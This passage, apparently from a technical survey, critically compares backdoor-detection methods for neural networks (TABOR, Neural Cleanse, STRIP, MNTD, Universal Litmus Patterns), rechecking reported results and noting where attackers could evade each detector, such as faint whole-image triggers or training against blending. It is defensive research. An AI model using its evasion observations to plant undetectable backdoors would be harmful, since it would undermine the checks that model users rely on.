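For example, an opaque 8-by-8 square in the corner of a 32-by-32 image scores about −6.9 (using natural logarithms) if all three rates are 100%. A trigger of 64 isolated pixels with the same rates scores about −4.1, although Neural Cleanse would give both a norm of 64. If the square covered the sign, and accuracy after cropping fell to 20%, the square's score would rise by 1.6.

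The formulas don't work well for black triggers. If black has the value 0, a black square on a black background is a black image, so the fourth penalty contains no information about the square's shape. The map F would also be empty, and the score would have no finite value. TABOR still detected all the black squares in the tests below, so the reconstructed patterns presumably contained other colours.

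### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Guo and colleagues trained 20 Trojaned networks and one clean network on each of two datasets, GTSRB and 50 classes of ImageNet. They planted the backdoors with BadNets-style poisoning, using one target label per dataset. Half of the triggers were plain squares, white for GTSRB and black for ImageNet, in the top left or bottom right corner. The others were Firefox logos in the top right or bottom left corner. The triggers ranged from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels on GTSRB and from 20 by 20 to 100 by 100 on ImageNet.

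Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a reconstruction overlaps the attacker's trigger. Precision is the share of the reconstructed mask that lies on the real trigger, recall is the share of the real trigger that the reconstruction covers, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Each row of the table covers ten networks and shows in how many of them a method flagged the true target label. The F1 averages count a reconstruction with no overlap as 0.

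| Triggers | Neural Cleanse, detected | TABOR, detected | Neural Cleanse, mean F1 | TABOR, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, white squares | 1 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GTSRB, logos | 4 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, black squares | 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, logos | 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The third row corrects an apparent misprint. For one black square, Guo and colleagues report an F1 of 0.616 for Neural Cleanse, but their precision of 0.598 and recall of 0.033 give an F1 of about 0.06.

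Neural Cleanse also flagged a wrong label in one GTSRB network and raised a false alarm on the clean GTSRB network. TABOR raised no false alarms on either clean network.

TABOR's reconstructions were sometimes worse. Its F1 was lower for three triggers: the 8-by-8 logo on GTSRB (0.443 against 0.556), the 14-by-14 logo in the same corner (0.432 against 0.450) and the 20-by-20 logo in the bottom left corner on ImageNet (0.018 against 0.239). Recall on GTSRB was lower in five of the 20 networks, including one with a white square, where it fell from 0.611 to 0.426. The gains were much larger for squares than for logos, as one would expect from penalties that favour solid, compact shapes.

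TABOR can identify the correct target label without recovering the trigger. For the 20-by-20 logo, its pattern covered 1.1% of the attacker's trigger, and 95% of the pattern lay outside it. Guo and colleagues define a pattern for the target label with almost no overlap as an "incorrect trigger", yet they count this network as a success in their table because the label was right.

Low recall is not necessarily a fault in a detector that looks for the smallest working pattern. For the 100-by-100 black square in the top left corner, Neural Cleanse had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.038. Its pattern lay entirely inside the real trigger and had a norm of about 380, less than 1% of the image area. Detection failed when the outlier rule compared the labels' norms, so the norms of the clean labels must have been similarly small or very uneven.

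Guo and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one network. TABOR identified both when they had different target labels. When they shared a label, TABOR and Neural Cleanse each reconstructed only one trigger. After the network had unlearned that trigger, TABOR found the second on GTSRB but not on ImageNet, while Neural Cleanse found it on neither. Both methods flagged the correct label in a face recogniser with a backdoor from the Trojan Attack, but reconstructed the trigger poorly.

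### The 2020 version

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, simplified the method considerably. Only the size penalty R₁ remains in the search. A separate pruning step then looks for the smallest part of the triggered images, marked by a refined mask m̂, that still produces the target label. The score becomes

A = log((|m| − |m̂|) / d²) − log(a₁)

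Pruning should remove more from a false pattern than from a real trigger. The formula counts the pixels removed, not the proportion, so it still partly measures size, since a 20-pixel pattern can't lose more than 20 pixels.

The new version covers five datasets, each with 20 Trojaned networks and one clean one. It also tests the new score on patterns from Neural Cleanse's search, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of TABOR's own search. The table gives the number of networks in which each combination of search and score flagged the true target label.

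| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse search, TABOR score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| LFW (faces) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total, out of 100 | 54 | 82 | 100 |

Changing the score accounts for 28 of the 46 extra detections. The effect is largest on ImageNet, which fits the black-square example above. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the score, because calculating the score also requires a pruned mask.

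The detection counts for Neural Cleanse on GTSRB and ImageNet are the same as in 2019, except that the new version reports a false alarm on the clean ImageNet network, which was correctly passed in the 2019 results. TABOR's average F1 scores, 0.638 on GTSRB and 0.424 on ImageNet, also match the 2019 averages, even though the search is different. Guo and colleagues may have carried these figures over without measuring them again.

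The TABOR paper also argues that better reconstructions lead to better repairs. After unlearning on GTSRB, triggered images still reached the target label 75.5% of the time with Neural Cleanse, 45.8% with the combined method and 1.5% with TABOR. Most of this gap comes from missed backdoors, which were never repaired. The combined method missed 9 of the 20 networks. If those kept their original success rate of 99.9%, the average for the 11 repaired networks was about 1.5%, the same as TABOR's. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 19% for the combined method against 5.8% for TABOR, so reconstruction quality may matter more there.

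The extra steps make trigger reconstruction two to three times slower than with Neural Cleanse.

### How far the tests support the claim

The 2019 threat model allows only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image. Guo and colleagues argue that a trigger in the middle could hide the object and make people suspicious. But TABOR's penalties favor triggers with these same properties, so the tests show how it performs when its assumptions hold. A faint pattern over the whole picture would violate those assumptions. In the 2019 score, F counts a pixel with a mask value of 0.1 as fully covered, so such a trigger would get the highest possible value for size.

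By 2020, Guo and colleagues conceded that an attacker has an incentive to break their assumptions and could bypass the detector. They recommended combining Neural Cleanse's search with their own score as a fallback, but did not test the combination on triggers that break those assumptions.

The evidence on false alarms is thin. TABOR passed all five clean networks in the 2020 tests, but a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of clean networks would still pass five in a row about one time in 20. Its results on Trojaned networks give some reason for concern, because in 11 of the 100, including 5 of the 20 on GTSRB, TABOR flagged at least one clean label as well as the true target. The same mistake on a clean network would make a customer reject a good model, though Guo and colleagues consider the extra flags on Trojaned networks harmless because they lead only to unnecessary repairs.

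### Why the two papers disagree on GTSRB

The result for white squares on GTSRB conflicts with the original Neural Cleanse paper. Wang and colleagues detected white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels in the bottom right corner, averaging the anomaly index over ten rounds. When Guo and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on squares from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels, it missed all five in the bottom right corner and four of the five in the top left. It also wrongly flagged Guo and colleagues' clean network, while Wang and colleagues' clean GTSRB network stayed below the threshold.

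Some explanations are unlikely. The trigger's position can't be responsible, since the bottom right squares did worst. The backdoors weren't weak either, because their average success rate was 99.9%, compared with 97.4% for Wang and colleagues' backdoors. Guo and colleagues ran the search on test images, but Wang and colleagues found that test images worked as well as training images. The networks were also similar, with six convolutional layers each.

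The reconstructed triggers suggest that the search itself is at fault. The norm of a reconstruction equals recall times the size of the real trigger, divided by precision. For the 6-by-6 square in the bottom right corner, Guo and colleagues give Neural Cleanse a recall of 0.750 and a precision of 0.186, so the norm was about 145. The attacker's own trigger has a norm of 36 and works almost every time, so the search stopped at a pattern four times larger than necessary. In the top left corner, the norms were 49 for the 6-by-6 square and 79 for the 8-by-8 square, again larger than the originals. By contrast, Wang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger of size 16 with a norm of 14.71.

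An inflated norm makes the target label look clean, so a search that penalised size too weakly or ended too early could explain the missed backdoors. Guo and colleagues say they used their own weight-adjustment procedure for Neural Cleanse as well, and it may have behaved differently from the original. But if they rounded the masks before measuring the overlap, the outlier rule used different norms from these.

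Chance and the choice of target label may also have contributed. All 20 Trojaned GTSRB networks share one target label, so if that label is hard to separate from the others, the difficulty would affect every result.

The 2019 paper is also inconsistent about Neural Cleanse. Guo and colleagues tested deeper networks with two triggers reused from their main experiments, the 8-by-8 white square in the bottom right corner on GTSRB and the 40-by-40 logo in the top right corner on ImageNet. According to the text, Neural Cleanse found the correct label for both, but the main results list both triggers as missed on the shallower networks. A caption nevertheless describes the two sets of results as consistent. For the GTSRB network with two target labels, Neural Cleanse failed to find the backdoors according to the text, but a caption reports that it detected them along with some false positives.

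The 5 detections out of 20 are therefore a poor estimate of how well Neural Cleanse can detect Trojans on GTSRB. TABOR's lead on that dataset would probably be smaller if the Neural Cleanse search reached norms as low as those Wang and colleagues obtained.

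## How does STRIP recognise a triggered input while the model is running?

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks each image that reaches the running model. Unlike Neural Cleanse and TABOR, it does not have to search for an unknown trigger, because the attacker supplies the trigger in the image.

An all-to-one trigger works on any image, so when it is present, the rest of the picture should hardly affect the prediction. Gao and colleagues test for this by blending the incoming image with clean ones. In their example, the trigger is a white square that makes a backdoored digit classifier predict 7. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the prediction changed from blend to blend. When they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time.

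Blending weakens the trigger as well as the digit. If both images have equal weight, each pixel in the blend is the average of the two, so a white trigger pixel blended with a black pixel becomes mid-grey. STRIP works only if the network still responds to this fainter trigger more strongly than to the two digits.

### From blended images to a score

For each incoming image, STRIP takes these steps:

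1. Make N copies of the image and blend each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a set the defender holds.
2. Send the blends to the model and read the probability of every label for each one.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ·log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability of label i.
4. Average the N entropies to get the image's score, H = (1/N)·Σ Hₙ, and flag the image if H is at or below a threshold.

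Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. It is zero when one label has all the probability. If two labels have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits. An even split among ten labels gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, the maximum for a ten-label network. For the 43 labels of GTSRB, the maximum is about 5.43 bits.

### Uncertainty is not the same as spread

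STRIP's score is the average uncertainty of the model's predictions on the individual blends. Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula does not compare the labels predicted for different blends.

STRIP can misjudge an image because its score depends on the entropy of each prediction, not on whether the label changes between blends. Suppose ten blends of a clean image receive ten different labels, each with a probability of 99%, and the other nine labels share the remaining 1% equally. Every prediction has an entropy of only 0.11 bits, so the score is 0.11. On CIFAR-10, where the thresholds lie between 0.2 and 0.5, STRIP would flag this image as triggered. STRIP can also miss a triggered image. If every blend receives the target label with a probability of 40%, and the other nine labels share the rest equally, the score is 2.87 and STRIP would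 not flag the image.

The method therefore needs the network's predictions on clean blends to be uncertain as well as varied. This is plausible, because a picture of a cat mixed with a truck contains evidence for both labels, but the effect can be weak. In one of the MNIST tests, clean digits scored an average of only 0.196 bits. A network that gave one label 97% and another 3% on every blend would score about the same.

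*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes the score differently, as the entropy of the average prediction. Averaging the probabilities before calculating the entropy would give 3.32 instead of 0.11 for the ten confident but conflicting blends. Entropies from papers that use different definitions are not comparable.

### Setting the threshold without triggered images

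The defender has no triggered images, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues score a set of clean images, assume the scores are normally distributed, and choose the threshold that would reject the desired share of them. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold should be 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27. The reported value is 0.28, and rounding could explain the difference.

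The normal distribution is only an approximation, since entropy can't be negative. With MNIST's mean of 0.196 and standard deviation of 0.074, an FRR of 0.05% would put the threshold at about −0.05, so STRIP would never flag any input.

A follow-up paper, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), drops this assumption and ranks the clean scores instead. With 2,000 clean images and an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score. This simpler rule needs many clean images, because with only 100 the threshold at the same FRR would be the lowest score, and one unusual image could determine it.

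The STRIP implementation in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses the lowest and highest scores from clean images as two thresholds (*detection_infer.strip*). It therefore also flags images whose blends give unusually uncertain predictions, which the original STRIP would pass.

STRIP uses clean images to blend with each input and to set the detection threshold. The images used for blending don't need to come from the model's own task. In the follow-up, Gao and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images with traffic signs, and traffic signs with CIFAR-10 images, and STRIP still caught every triggered image in the test. The images used to set the threshold must resemble the inputs the model will receive, because clean scores differ so much between networks.

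### The 2019 results

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images and N = 100. MNIST had two triggers, a nine-pixel square and a heart pattern the size of the whole image. CIFAR-10 had one small and one large trigger, and GTSRB had the same small trigger as CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean score | Threshold at 1% FRR | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
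|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.1% | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% | 0% |

The abstract reports an overall FAR of less than 1% at an FRR of 1%. The average of all five rows is 0.37%, but the FAR for the square on MNIST was 1.85%, or 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits. This contradicts the statement in the body of the paper that an FRR of 1% always kept the FAR below 1%. Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of 0.46%, which may be an average over four cases, since it equals 1.85% divided by four.

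MNIST is difficult because its clean scores are already close to zero, which forces the threshold down to 0.026. STRIP therefore detects a triggered digit only if the model's predictions are almost completely certain on all 100 blends. A single blend with a prediction split evenly across the ten classes would add 0.033 to the average, which alone would put the digit above the threshold. The heart trigger had the same problem when the FRR was lowered to 0.5%, and its FAR rose from 0% to 1.5%.

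On CIFAR-10, the clean and triggered scores were far apart. With the small trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001. Gao and colleagues therefore report an FRR and FAR of 0%, which a defender could achieve on these images by setting the threshold at the lowest clean score. That threshold guarantees an FRR of 0% only on the clean images used to set it, and new clean images could score lower. With no misses among 2,000 triggered images, the true FAR could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

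The follow-up includes a harder test on a GTSRB network that Wang and colleagues had published with Neural Cleanse. STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at an FRR of 3%, and 5.95% at an FRR of 5%. The trigger worked only 97.44% of the time, so some of the missed images may have been harmless. But if that rate also held for the test images, failed triggers could account for at most 2.56 percentage points of the misses.

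### Transparent, large and multiple triggers

To find out how faint a trigger can be, Gao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the small trigger at transparencies from 50% to 90%. At 90% (a mask value of 0.1), the trigger was almost invisible but still worked on 99.93% of images. STRIP missed 0.10% of these triggered images at an FRR of 0.5%, and none at the lower transparencies. But at 80% and 90% transparency, some triggered images scored higher than the lowest-scoring clean image, so no threshold could have sorted every image correctly.

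The STRIP paper also tests a Hello Kitty picture that covers the whole image at 70% transparency. This trigger's mask values sum to about 307, whereas Neural Cleanse worked on GTSRB only up to a sum of 196. STRIP narrowly separated all the clean images from the triggered ones, with a highest triggered score of 0.0024 and a lowest clean score of 0.0035. Trigger size affects STRIP less than Neural Cleanse because STRIP never measures the trigger. A larger trigger may even help STRIP, since more of it remains visible in a blend.

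STRIP also works well when one network contains several backdoors. With ten triggers for ten different labels, the highest FAR was 0.1%, for the "airplane" label, at an FRR of 0.5%. With ten triggers for the same label, STRIP made no errors. Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP doesn't need most labels to be clean, because it scores each image separately.

Most of these tests used a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers. A network with two convolutional layers and 70% accuracy did slightly worse, with a FAR of 0.6% at an FRR of 1% and 0.9% at an FRR of 0.5%. In most of the triggered images that STRIP missed, the trigger had also failed to produce the target label. The FAR therefore overstates the danger, because a triggered image that receives its correct label does no harm.

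### Networks with only two labels

Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP can work with only two labels, but it loses some accuracy. About half of the random clean inputs belong to the same class as the incoming input, and mixing two inputs of the same class may not change the prediction.

Gao and colleagues faced this problem in a follow-up that extended STRIP to text, where replacing words can remove part of the trigger. They made copies of a film review, replaced 70% of the words in each with important words from other reviews, and checked whether the model still confidently labelled the copies positive or negative. The trigger was seven words at fixed positions, and about two remained in each copy on average. With the detection threshold set to reject 3% of clean reviews, STRIP missed 10.3% of triggered ones. The miss rate fell to 2.05% when the replacement words came only from reviews of the opposite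 class. The defender doesn't need to know the review's true class for this, because the opposite class is the one the model didn't predict.

STRIP also extends to sound, where the defender can add recordings together much as they blend images.

### When the trigger does not survive blending

Later researchers have found STRIP much less reliable on images. They report AUC, calculated over images instead of models. The clear gap in the 2019 CIFAR-10 tests would give an AUC of 100%.

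In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran STRIP's official code on CIFAR-10 and got an AUC of 93.1% for a small patch in the corner. For the "Blend" attack, which mixes a picture faintly into the image, the AUC was 45.3%, slightly worse than guessing. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that STRIP detected Blend better than the patch on the same dataset, with AUCs of 73.9% and 64.1%. On GTSRB, they got 95.3% for the patch and 91.5% for Blend.

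All of these attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of triggered images, so weak backdoors can't explain the low figures. This also casts doubt on the principle in Gao and colleagues' follow-up that stronger attacks are easier to detect. STRIP depends on how well the trigger works after blending, but the attack success rate is measured on unblended images. A network trained only on unblended triggers may not respond to a faded one.

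*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) also objects that blending, which covers the whole image, can obscure the trigger, making the predictions as uncertain as those for a clean image. Whether this happens could depend on the contrast between the trigger and the blending images, the blending weights and how the attacker trained the network. The type of network alone is an unlikely cause. Hou and colleagues and Le and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, while Gao and colleagues had no misses in their follow-up on ResNet20 and ResNet44, which have the same general design.

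The same limit appears in a recent adaptation of STRIP to GUI agents, AI systems that operate software through its screen. *IDEA* (2026) set the threshold using 1,000 clean steps, aiming for 1% false alarms. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps in which the trigger was a visible patch and wrongly flagged 1.1% of clean steps. It caught at most 16.9% of steps with other kinds of trigger.

Even if a trigger survives blending, it may no longer determine the prediction. A source-specific or all-to-all backdoor depends on the class of the image, which blending disturbs. An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the network to give uncertain predictions on blended images that contain the trigger.

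### The added delay

A larger N makes the score more stable but requires more predictions. Scores vary between clean images because some images are easier to classify than others and because STRIP blends each image with a different random set of images. Averaging reduces only the second kind of variation, whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Gao and colleagues therefore increase N until the standard deviation of the clean scores levels off, which the defender can do without any triggered images.

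For GTSRB, N = 10 was enough to separate all clean and triggered images. The check took about 6.1 milliseconds (0.1 for blending and 6.025 for the ten predictions), compared with 4.63 for a normal prediction. Ten predictions take little longer than one because a graphics processor handles them as a batch. Running the check after the normal prediction takes about 10.8 milliseconds in total. Running both at once would reduce the wait, but not the amount of computation.

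The ratio of 1.32 between the two times does not hold for every model. On the film-review classifier, with N = 20, the check took 49.33 milliseconds, about 4.2 times the 11.77 milliseconds for a normal prediction. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), puts STRIP's running time at more than six times that of the original model. The error rates in the results table come from tests with N = 100, so a defender who uses ten blends can't assume the same accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

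### What a flagged image proves

STRIP needs clean images, a trigger that survives blending, and the arrival of a triggered image. If the attacker waits a year before using the backdoor, STRIP has nothing to detect until then. So a customer can't use it to approve a model before deployment, and a long period without suspicious scores doesn't show that the model is clean.

A low score suggests that an image carries a trigger. Gao and colleagues also conclude from it that the model is very likely Trojaned, since a clean network should not give the same confident answer whatever the blend. That conclusion is less reliable when triggered images are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 incoming images carry a trigger and STRIP catches all of them. At an FRR of 1%, it would also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one flagged image in eleven would be triggered. A clean model would produce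 almost as many alarms.

The scores can be more informative than the number of alarms. On CIFAR-10, the triggered images scored far below every clean image in the test, so several images scoring that low, all with the same predicted label, would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than one image just under the threshold. The defender could then examine the flagged images for a shared pattern, since each triggered image, unlike a reconstructed trigger, contains the attacker's actual pattern.

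## How does MNTD learn to tell Trojaned models from clean ones?

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) learns its detection rule from examples. The defender trains thousands of small networks, plants backdoors in half of them, and then trains another network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two halves apart by their outputs. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and STRIP instead each apply a rule that researchers worked out in advance, such as treating an unusually small reconstructed trigger as a sign of a backdoor.

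The defender must know the suspect model's task, including its labels and input format, and have some clean examples. Xu and colleagues gave the defender 2% of the training data and the attacker a separate 50%, which on CIFAR-10 is 1,000 and 25,000 images. The method also assumes that real backdoors affect a network's outputs in much the same way as the ones the defender plants.

### Jumbo learning

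The defender trains 2,048 clean shadow models, which differ only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 Trojaned ones. Since the attacker's trigger is unknown, each Trojaned shadow model gets its own randomly chosen backdoor. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. Their formula for adding a trigger is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·Δ + α·x)

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with the transparency α written separately, so the mask m contains only zeros and ones. At α = 0.9, the pattern contributes a tenth of the value of each pixel it covers.

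For each Trojaned shadow model on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the defender draws five settings at random:

- The mask covers the whole image with a probability of 20%. Otherwise it is a square of between 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels, in any position.
- The pattern has a random value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
- The transparency is between 0.8 and 0.95 for whole-image patterns. A quarter of the squares are opaque, and the rest have a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8.
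- The target label can be any of the ten.
- The poisoning share is between 5% and 50%.

The defender adds poisoned copies of that share of the clean images to the dataset and keeps the originals.

With these probabilities, about 410 of the 2,048 models have a whole-image pattern, about 410 have an opaque square, and about 1,230 have a semi-transparent square. Every backdoor is all-to-one, so the meta-classifier is not trained on any all-to-all, source-specific or sample-specific examples.

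### Ten queries and one score

The meta-classifier can't take a whole network as input, so the defender describes each network by its answers to ten fixed queries:

R(f) = [f(q₁), f(q₂), …, f(q₁₀)]

Each query q is an array of the same size as an ordinary input, and f(q) is the list of the network's outputs for q, one per label. For a ten-label network, R(f) contains 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a network with two fully connected layers, turns these numbers into a single score. A higher score means f is more likely to be Trojaned.

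According to Qiu and colleagues, who reran the released code, MNTD uses a network's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. If a web service returns only the probabilities, the defender could train the meta-classifier on their logarithms, which differ from the logits only by a constant for each query.

### Tuning the queries

In the simplest version, the queries are random noise and only the meta-classifier is trained. But clean and Trojaned networks behave alike on most inputs, so random queries may reveal little. Query tuning therefore adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier together to minimise

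Σᵢ L(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

The sum runs over all the shadow models. META is the meta-classifier's score and θ its weights. The label bᵢ is 1 for a Trojaned shadow model and 0 for a clean one, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The training works as follows:

1. Fill the ten queries with random noise.
2. Send them to the shadow models and collect the outputs.
3. Calculate the scores and the loss.
4. Use Adam to adjust the meta-classifier's weights and every value in the queries. The shadow models' weights stay fixed.
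5. Repeat from step 2.

On CIFAR-10, the ten queries contain 30,720 adjustable values. To adjust one of them, Adam needs to know how it affects the loss. By the chain rule, with s for the score, this is

∂L/∂q = ∂L/∂s · ∂s/∂f(q) · ∂f(q)/∂q

The first two factors depend on the meta-classifier. The third measures how the shadow model's outputs change with the query, so tuning the query requires the shadow models' weights but not the suspect model's.

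The idea comes from earlier work on extracting information from models whose internals are hidden. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh and colleagues used a similar technique to infer a network's architecture, optimisation algorithm and training dataset from its outputs. Xu and colleagues use it to infer only whether a network contains a backdoor.

On MNIST, the tuned queries contain small local patterns and don't look like digits. Xu and colleagues think this is because most of the planted triggers are small and local too.

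### Judging a suspect model

To test a new model, the defender sends it the ten queries, feeds its outputs to the meta-classifier and reads the score. This takes milliseconds, and the same queries and meta-classifier work for any number of suspect models trained for the same task.

The defender still needs a threshold for the score. The paper gives no method for choosing one, and the released code uses the median score of the models in the test set. That makes sense only if about half of them are Trojaned, and a customer with one suspect model has no such test set. Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models, testing five meta-classifiers each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%, no better than guessing.

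The test models' scores had shifted as a group. For one MNIST meta-classifier, the median score was −4.69 for the shadow models but 15.70 for the test models, so nearly all the test models, clean or Trojaned, were on the same side of the threshold. The AUC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on how the models are ranked, and that ranking could still be almost perfect. Choosing a better threshold would require clean reference models trained as thoroughly as the suspect model, and a defender with 2% of the data can't easily produce them.

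### Why poor shadow models can still teach the detector

Shadow models trained on so little data are weak classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones reach 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean target models. On MNIST, the figures are 95% and 98%.

The meta-classifier only needs a consistent difference between the clean and Trojaned shadow models, which learn from the same small dataset, so the shadow models don't have to classify images correctly. A backdoor is easier to learn than the main task because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, whereas photographs of cats vary. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the training, the Trojaned CIFAR-10 shadow models classified only 38% of clean images correctly, but their triggers worked 82% of the time.

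The meta-classifier learns from weak models but must then classify better ones. It did so with an average AUC of 97% in tests by Xu and colleagues, but Qiu and colleagues found that this result depends on how long the target models are trained. The released code trains CIFAR-10 shadow models for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, and target models for 4 epochs on 25,000. With batches of 100 images, a clean model of either kind receives 1,000 weight updates.

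Qiu and colleagues trained the clean target models for eight epochs instead of four, and the AUC for square triggers fell from 96% to 50%. They also trained 20 clean and 20 Trojaned networks of a different architecture, VGG11, for 50 epochs each, and the AUC was 43%. When they trained the clean networks for 100 epochs, the AUC was 13%, which means that clean networks usually scored higher than Trojaned ones.

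They conclude that the meta-classifier gives high scores to well-trained models in general. In the original tests, Trojaned models may have scored higher because they had learned the easy backdoor task thoroughly. Jumbo learning could strengthen this effect because it adds poisoned copies to the clean dataset instead of replacing images, so a Trojaned model receives 5% to 50% more updates than a clean one in the same number of epochs. A meta-classifier could use that difference to tell the models apart without detecting any backdoor.

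### Removing parts of the method

Query tuning affects MNTD's performance more than the number of shadow models does. Without tuning, the AUC that Xu and colleagues measured fell by as much as 30%. For square triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 128 clean and 128 Trojaned shadow models were enough for good results, although adding more kept raising the AUC.

Xu and colleagues also tried to do without Trojaned shadow models. In this one-class version, the meta-classifier learns what clean models have in common and flags any model that differs. It minimises

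½·‖θ‖² + (1/ν)·(1/n)·Σᵢ max(0, ρ − META(R(fᵢ); θ)) − ρ

over the weights θ, the queries and the bar ρ, which is the score that clean models should reach. The middle term penalises each of the n clean shadow models that scores below the bar. The last term pushes the bar up, the first keeps the weights small, and ν sets how strictly the penalty applies.

The results were erratic. The AUC was 62% for square triggers on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. For whole-image triggers, it was 74% on CIFAR-10 but no better than chance on MNIST. On a dataset of Irish electricity readings, where the task is to tell households from businesses, the AUC was 94% for short triggers and 99.98% for triggers spread over the whole record. Xu and colleagues don't identify the cause. One likely problem is that the target models learned from 25 times as much data as the shadow models, so they differ even without a Trojan.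 Without Trojaned examples, the meta-classifier can't learn which differences to ignore.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues developed a very similar detector in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020). They too optimise a few input images together with a classifier that takes the networks' logits as input. Their objective adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the images smoother, and their classifier has one layer instead of two.

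The two methods differ more in their training examples. MNTD uses weak models trained on little data, while Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks per dataset to nearly the best accuracy then achievable. They made 20 triggers by hand and used ten to train the detector and the other ten to test it. Each backdoor sends images from one source class to one target label.

Kolouri and colleagues also trained a classifier on the networks' outputs for random noise, which isolates the effect of tuning the queries. The table gives the AUC.

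| Dataset and type of network | 10 noise images | 1 tuned image | 5 tuned images | 10 tuned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 86% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 59% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 54% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 58% | 55% | 96% | 96% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 54% | 86% | 94% | 92% |

Noise works fairly well on MNIST but performs close to chance on the harder datasets. Five tuned images do almost as well as ten, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the number of queries has little effect.

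Kolouri and colleagues think that each tuned image comes to contain many possible triggers, so a Trojaned network is likely to respond to at least one of them. If so, the triggers used in training should affect detection, and they do to some extent. On GTSRB, a detector trained on 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 83% on networks with 5-by-5 triggers. A detector trained on 5-by-5 triggers had an AUC of 80% on networks with 7-by-7 triggers.

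### Backdoors outside the training distribution

MNTD's random settings can't cover every attack, so Xu and colleagues tested it on backdoors that jumbo learning never produces. The first five rows of the table cover triggers with new shapes and random pixel values. The next two cover attacks that don't poison the original training data. The last two cover familiar kinds of backdoors, but with shadow models trained on a substitute dataset.

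| What was new to the meta-classifier | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple shape | 96.73% | 89.38% |
| Marks in the corners | 98.74% | 93.09% |
| Diagonal | 99.80% | 97.57% |
| Heart shape | 99.01% | 93.82% |
| Watermark | 99.93% | 97.32% |
| Trojan Attack | 99.99% | 98.87% |
| Latent attack | 99.07% | 92.78% |
| Substitute data, square triggers | 98.82% | 83.41% |
| Substitute data, whole-image triggers | 99.57% | 93.78% |

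New trigger shapes hardly affect detection. The training triggers either change at most 25 pixels or, in a fifth of the shadow models, cover the whole image, and the new shapes lie between these two kinds. Xu and colleagues overlook the whole-image patterns when they stress that the new triggers change many more pixels than the training triggers. In a harder test, the trigger was four separate pixels, one in each corner, and the AUC was 100% on MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

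In the Trojan Attack, which Xu and colleagues call a parameter attack, the attacker retrains a finished model. In a latent attack, the attacker releases a model that shows no malicious behaviour until the customer fine-tunes it for a particular task. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both the shadow models and the target models before testing for latent attacks.

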